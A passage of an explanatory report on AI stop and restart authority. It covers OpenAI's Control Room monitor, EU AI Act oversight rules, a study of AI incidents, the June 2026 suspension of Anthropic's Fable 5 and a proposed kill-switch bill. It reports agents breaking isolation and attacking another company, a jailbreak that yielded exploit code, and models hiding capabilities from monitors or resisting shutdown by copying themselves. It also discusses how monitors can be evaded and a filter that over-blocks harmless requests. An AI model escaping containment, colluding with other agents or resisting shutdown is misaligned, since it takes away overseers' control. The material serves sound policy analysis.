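4. The software refuses the job's next request, and the model produces nothing more for it.

*OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, from the Russian news site The Insider, reports that the monitor is itself an AI model. The monitor can pause a job without human consent but cannot take the job over.

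The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software reuses recent permissions for a short time instead of checking every request. OpenAI wants to reduce this to zero, but most of the delay comes before the stop. If the alert came after 15 minutes and staff took half an hour to decide, a job would run for 45 minutes and 35 seconds after the problem began. Removing the 35 seconds would shorten that by about 1%, while letting the monitor order the stop as soon as it raised the alert would shorten it by about 66%.

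Control Room enforces its decisions in the software that runs the models, rather than relying on the job's own code to comply. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that researchers write and change job code all the time, which makes it a poor place for a safety function. The software that runs the models is more uniform, and every request has to pass through it. Chemical plants similarly separate control from protection. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, because Control Room cannot refuse permission to a job that never requests it.

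If Control Room fails, all requests are denied until it returns. An attacker therefore cannot make a model run unchecked by disabling Control Room, but could stop all of OpenAI's research that way. For research jobs, stopping is better than running unchecked. The same design would be riskier for a public model that hospitals or network defenders were relying on when the failure happened. Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI has other systems for taking down its public models.

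When Control Room halts a model, it cuts off the model's output, but the job's own code can keep running. That code possibly includes a program the model wrote and started earlier, such as a script that copies files. OpenAI needs its other barriers, such as isolated computers and blocked networks, to contain whatever keeps running.

The July incident shows how widely a problem can spread before anyone acts. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. One order to Control Room stops everything under a single identification number. If agents under many numbers were cooperating, someone would first have to work out which jobs were involved, or else stop every job.

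### Who may restart, and what remains undisclosed

Restarting jobs involves more people than stopping them. After the July incident, OpenAI assessed individual jobs before letting them resume. According to its *Path to Astra*, it held back its largest training run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to customers.

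Senior managers probably make the final decisions on the largest questions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for releasing a model, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. In its November account, the company writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves open how often that happens.

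This arrangement only partly satisfies the principle that nobody should both gain from a release and be the only one to authorise it. OpenAI's leaders are responsible for its revenue and compete with other laboratories. The board committee is under less of that pressure, but its oversight is a strong check only if it learns of a restart beforehand and can refuse it. OpenAI has shown that it will accept delays by pausing training twice in three months and cancelling a release. However, the leaders whom an independent check would have to restrain made those decisions themselves, so the decisions are weak evidence of what would happen if the leaders disagreed with their safety staff.

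It is less clear how a single job is released if the monitor halted it by mistake, because ETV Bharat's account of Control Room ends when the model's output stops. Letting the researcher who owns the job release it would make the halt a weak protection, but if only a distant committee could do so, researchers would soon press for a less sensitive monitor.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI also has not disclosed how often Control Room has stopped jobs, how many of those stops followed false alerts, or any independent test of the system. Outsiders would need this information to judge how much authority the monitor should have. Wrongly stopping a large training run costs far more than wrongly stopping a small job. It might therefore be reasonable to let the monitor halt small jobs on its own and to give staff a few minutes to object before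 it halts the largest ones, provided the halt goes ahead if nobody objects.

### Outside evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman committed his company to it. Perez notes that the proposal concerns the pace of development, not how to stop a running system.

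Perez thinks independent evaluators should have an enforceable right to see the evidence that a stop must be based on. This right would not let them stop anything themselves.

Evaluators who can see that evidence could expose a weak monitor or a careless restart, and the prospect of a critical report may make managers more careful. But a report would probably take weeks, and in September the model was in contact with the outside chatbot within minutes. An evaluator who noticed something like that would still have to persuade an employee to act.

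OpenAI could give embedded evaluators the power to order a halt through Control Room but no say over restarts. Evaluators would gain nothing from a needless stop, and staff could limit the research time lost to a wrongful one by reviewing it quickly. The company could also cap the job-hours that each evaluator may stop, as it might for the monitor. In return, evaluators would have to give up some independence, because someone who can stop a run shares responsibility for letting it continue.

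## What do laws require, and who has the last word under them?

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly chose their own arrangements for refusing, halting and restarting. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known attempt to make such arrangements compulsory. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess borrowers or help run an electricity supply. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for such systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses like these, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

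### What the EU's rules require

Article 14 requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to build it so that the people overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse its output in a particular case. They must also be able to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, chooses the overseers.

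Article 26(5) also requires deployers to suspend use of a system and inform the supplier and the national authority if they have reason to think it may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. For example, a hospital would have to stop using triage software that had begun to rank patients with chest pain too low.

Perez finds that the Act leaves the most important questions open. The overseer may press the button, but no public authority can order anyone to press it. An authority can make a company withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but may give it up to 15 working days to do so. The deployer decides whether the evidence justifies a suspension, and relies heavily on the supplier's instructions. The Act also does not define a safe state or set conditions for resuming, so the hospital might switch the software back on after a reassuring phone call or wait for proof of a repair.

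The duty to act can also fall on a firm that is less able to stop the system than the original developer is. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes over the supplier's duties, but the original developer may still run the underlying model on its own servers.

The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot. A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

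### Overruling a machine that has already stopped

A stop button does not help when a machine has wrongly stopped or refused to act. If an AI system at a waterworks shuts down a pump because it mistakes a faulty sensor reading for a burst pipe, the overseer needs the other power in Article 14, the power to reverse the system's output, to get the pump running again.

This power is compatible with hard protection. The Act requires oversight powers only where they are appropriate and proportionate, and the overseer does not have to be the person at the controls. The waterworks could therefore lock out the pump's operator while still letting a duty engineer reverse the shutdown.

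People whom a system refuses have weaker rights. If a bank uses a high-risk system to help turn someone down, that person can ask for an explanation of the system's role and complain to an authority, which only has to take the complaint into account. From January 2027, Colorado will let consumers request human review of certain adverse decisions "to the extent commercially reasonable". California's robotaxi law goes further by letting a firefighter have a stopped car moved. None of these rules helps a user when a chatbot's filter blocks a harmless request.

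### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez's study is the broadest evidence on how often nobody stops an AI system during an incident. He used 80 of 1,480 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, to develop his coding rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then independently classified the other 1,400. He dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these (about 80%), nobody stopped the system.

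Most of the 241 stops came from institutions. Companies withdrew or suspended systems in 76 cases, government agencies acted in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system accounted for only 32.

Among the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had an available means of stopping the system in 340 but did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technical means was missing:

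| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

A new legal power would therefore do little to prevent most of the physical harms. When a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child, for example, even a regulator with full authority over the robot could not have intervened in time.

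Legal gaps make up 80% of the total, partly because of a coding rule. Perez classified harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as lacking legal authority. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 legal gaps. Without those, 175 legal gaps and 126 technical ones would remain, a legal share of 58%.

The models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system in 80% of the retained incidents, but about whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Matching answers could also be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models agreed and changed the answers for five. It is also unclear what counts as a "stop". He counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash in 2018, but not the mall's decision to take its robots off patrol within days of the collision.

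Because the database collects reported harms, it may omit systems that someone stopped in time, and it will omit most wrongful refusals. The study is good evidence that reported harms usually go uninterrupted, but it cannot show how many additional stops would have done more good than harm.

### Forty instruments and no rules for restarting

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found a binding requirement to stop something in only seven. The fraction depends on how he counted. Thirteen of the forty are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would make the fraction seven out of 28. Another twelve are international texts, technical standards and corporate commitments, most of which could not be legally binding. None of the forty settles who may authorise a system's return to service, or on what evidence.

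Several of the seven have a narrow purpose. California's AI Transparency Act requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. Two Chinese measures deal with services that carry illegal content or pose security threats. Vietnam's law divides responsibilities between developers and the state most clearly. After a serious incident, developers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can require a suspension when necessary.

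Since 2020, Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has let the head of any central government agency ask a company to shut a system down to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to, which leaves it room to dispute the danger during the emergency. The science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company might also receive a request it cannot carry out. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to make the shutdown work.

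No law in the survey covers the servers, chips or electricity that AI agents depend on. An agent's program often runs on one company's server while another company runs the model, so stopping either leaves the other working. Neither stop would recall payments and messages the agent had already sent.

### The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether a model was safe to leave running. Anthropic had released it on 9 June as Claude Fable 5, the filtered public version, and Mythos 5, the less restricted one.

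On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn him that users could get around the safeguards, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

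The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, without explaining the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

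#### What each side argued

The Korean technology site Digital Today reports that the administration had asked the National Security Agency to review Amazon's findings and considered the evidence sufficient. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. By this account, the order was a last resort. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, adds that officials were reportedly worried about unauthorised Chinese access.

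Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguard bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. The company argues that no safeguard in the industry is immune to such bypasses, so applying the same standard elsewhere would halt nearly all new models. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

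The public evidence favours Anthropic on this bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested, some of them much weaker, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the government disclosed no specific finding to counter them. The government's broader worry was more reasonable, since Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a way around most of a model's safeguards at once.

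#### A stop that did not fit the danger

The government probably used export-control law because it was quick. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately by letter. The department had done this with advanced chips, but never before to control access to an AI model. A Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on whether the law covers people who only use a model on American servers. On 23 June an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, filed the first lawsuit against the order, according to War on the Rocks.

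Export law also limited the order to foreigners, which fit the danger poorly because a method of attacking computers is just as dangerous in an American's hands. In practice the ban was far too broad, because it removed a model used by hundreds of millions of people when the evidence concerned one technique. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, plausibly reads this as a contested safety intervention carried out with the wrong legal tool.

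#### The return

On 26 June the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after the order.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which is a drawback of the settlement for users. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and quick reports of serious bypasses.

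Only Anthropic could switch the models off, but the government had the last word on the halt and the restart. Neither was neutral, because Anthropic loses money when a model is offline and the administration was already fighting the company in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also publicly celebrated the order. The rule that nobody who gains from a release should be the only one to authorise it should therefore extend to halts, so that nobody who gains from a halt is the only one able to lift it.

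### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, responded on 23 July with a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

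The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after any of these incidents, if it occurred outside structured testing:

- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
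- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by removing its own safety restrictions.

The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

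*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill partly as an answer to the June dispute, but the bill probably would not have authorised the June order. Amazon's researchers found the bypass by testing the model, nobody reported any harm, and the model had not escaped anyone's control. The bill better fits the case of OpenAI's agents, which broke out of their test environment and attacked another company, although OpenAI might argue that this was still part of a structured test.

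The bill also would not regulate restarting, since it sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it. Semafor notes that a capable model might resist shutdown by copying itself or disabling the switch. To meet the bill's requirements, a company would need a shutdown that works even if the model resists.

Congress has not passed the bill. According to Perez, it was still with a House subcommittee in early October. It will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

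### Who should have the power?

Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) describes a choice between trusting companies with huge commercial incentives to decide and leaving the decision to governments, which risks secretive decisions with little public approval. Most proposals try to divide the power between the two.

Just before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had proposed that a qualified third party test powerful models and that the government be able to use the results to block those with unacceptable risks. An independent tester could have checked Amazon's claim before anyone lost access. The tester would need to be independent of both the government and the company, and that independence depends on who appoints and pays it.

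A second proposal would define the evidence that justifies a stop. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are drafting a scale to rate how severe a bypass is. It would measure how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. But companies that sell AI models are writing the scale, so a government would have reason to set its own thresholds.

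Perez wants the law to require a way to stop an agent at each place where it can be halted, including the tools it uses and the servers it runs on. In an emergency, a public authority could order cloud providers and other infrastructure companies to interrupt specified activity. This would work even if the developer refused to act or had lost control. The authority would have to give its reasons, set the conditions for resuming, and name the people who may certify that the company has met them. The order would expire after a short period unless the authority showed a fresh need. Perez would also give supervising authorities the same right to see the evidence as independent evaluators would have under his proposal.

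Other researchers have suggested chips that work only while a regulator or manufacturer keeps renewing their permission. This would help against a system that evades an ordinary stop order, but a missed or withheld renewal could also halt harmless work on a very large scale.

#### Political misuse

A government that can switch off an AI model can use that power against a company it dislikes. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the June order disabled a model that the government had reviewed before launch and whose maker was suing the administration. R Street Institute, another think tank, asks whether any reported vulnerability would now be enough to shut a model down. These facts do not prove a political motive, but a company cannot easily disprove a danger if officials will not describe it.

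Requiring stated reasons and a court's approval would make misuse harder, but courts can be too slow for an attack that spreads within minutes. Perez's short-lived orders are a sensible compromise, because the authority could act at once and those affected could get a prompt review. A stricter law could require a court or independent panel to approve any renewal.

#### Stopping too much

The calculation that limits a machine's authority can also limit a government's. Suppose losing a widely used model costs its users $20 million a day, and society can tolerate a $100 million loss from one mistaken order. A shutdown order should then lapse after five days unless someone independent has confirmed it. A mistaken order that lasted 19 days, like the one in June, would cost $380 million. Suspending only the dangerous pattern of use might cost $1 million a day, so a mistaken suspension could last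 100 days before it reached the $100 million limit.

If the danger is real, letting an order lapse because a panel was slow would release a dangerous system. For the most serious dangers, the law could let the authority extend the order once, for a fixed period, while the panel finishes its work.

OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request but objected to this informal control. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that such a process "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend computer networks. A voluntary delay is harder to challenge than an order, because there may be no formal decision for a court to review.

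The people who depend on a model have little say in most of these plans. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, only the company that received an order could appeal, so a hospital that lost its software would have to rely on the company to do so. Perez would open the review to everyone affected and require hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to maintain a minimum service without AI.
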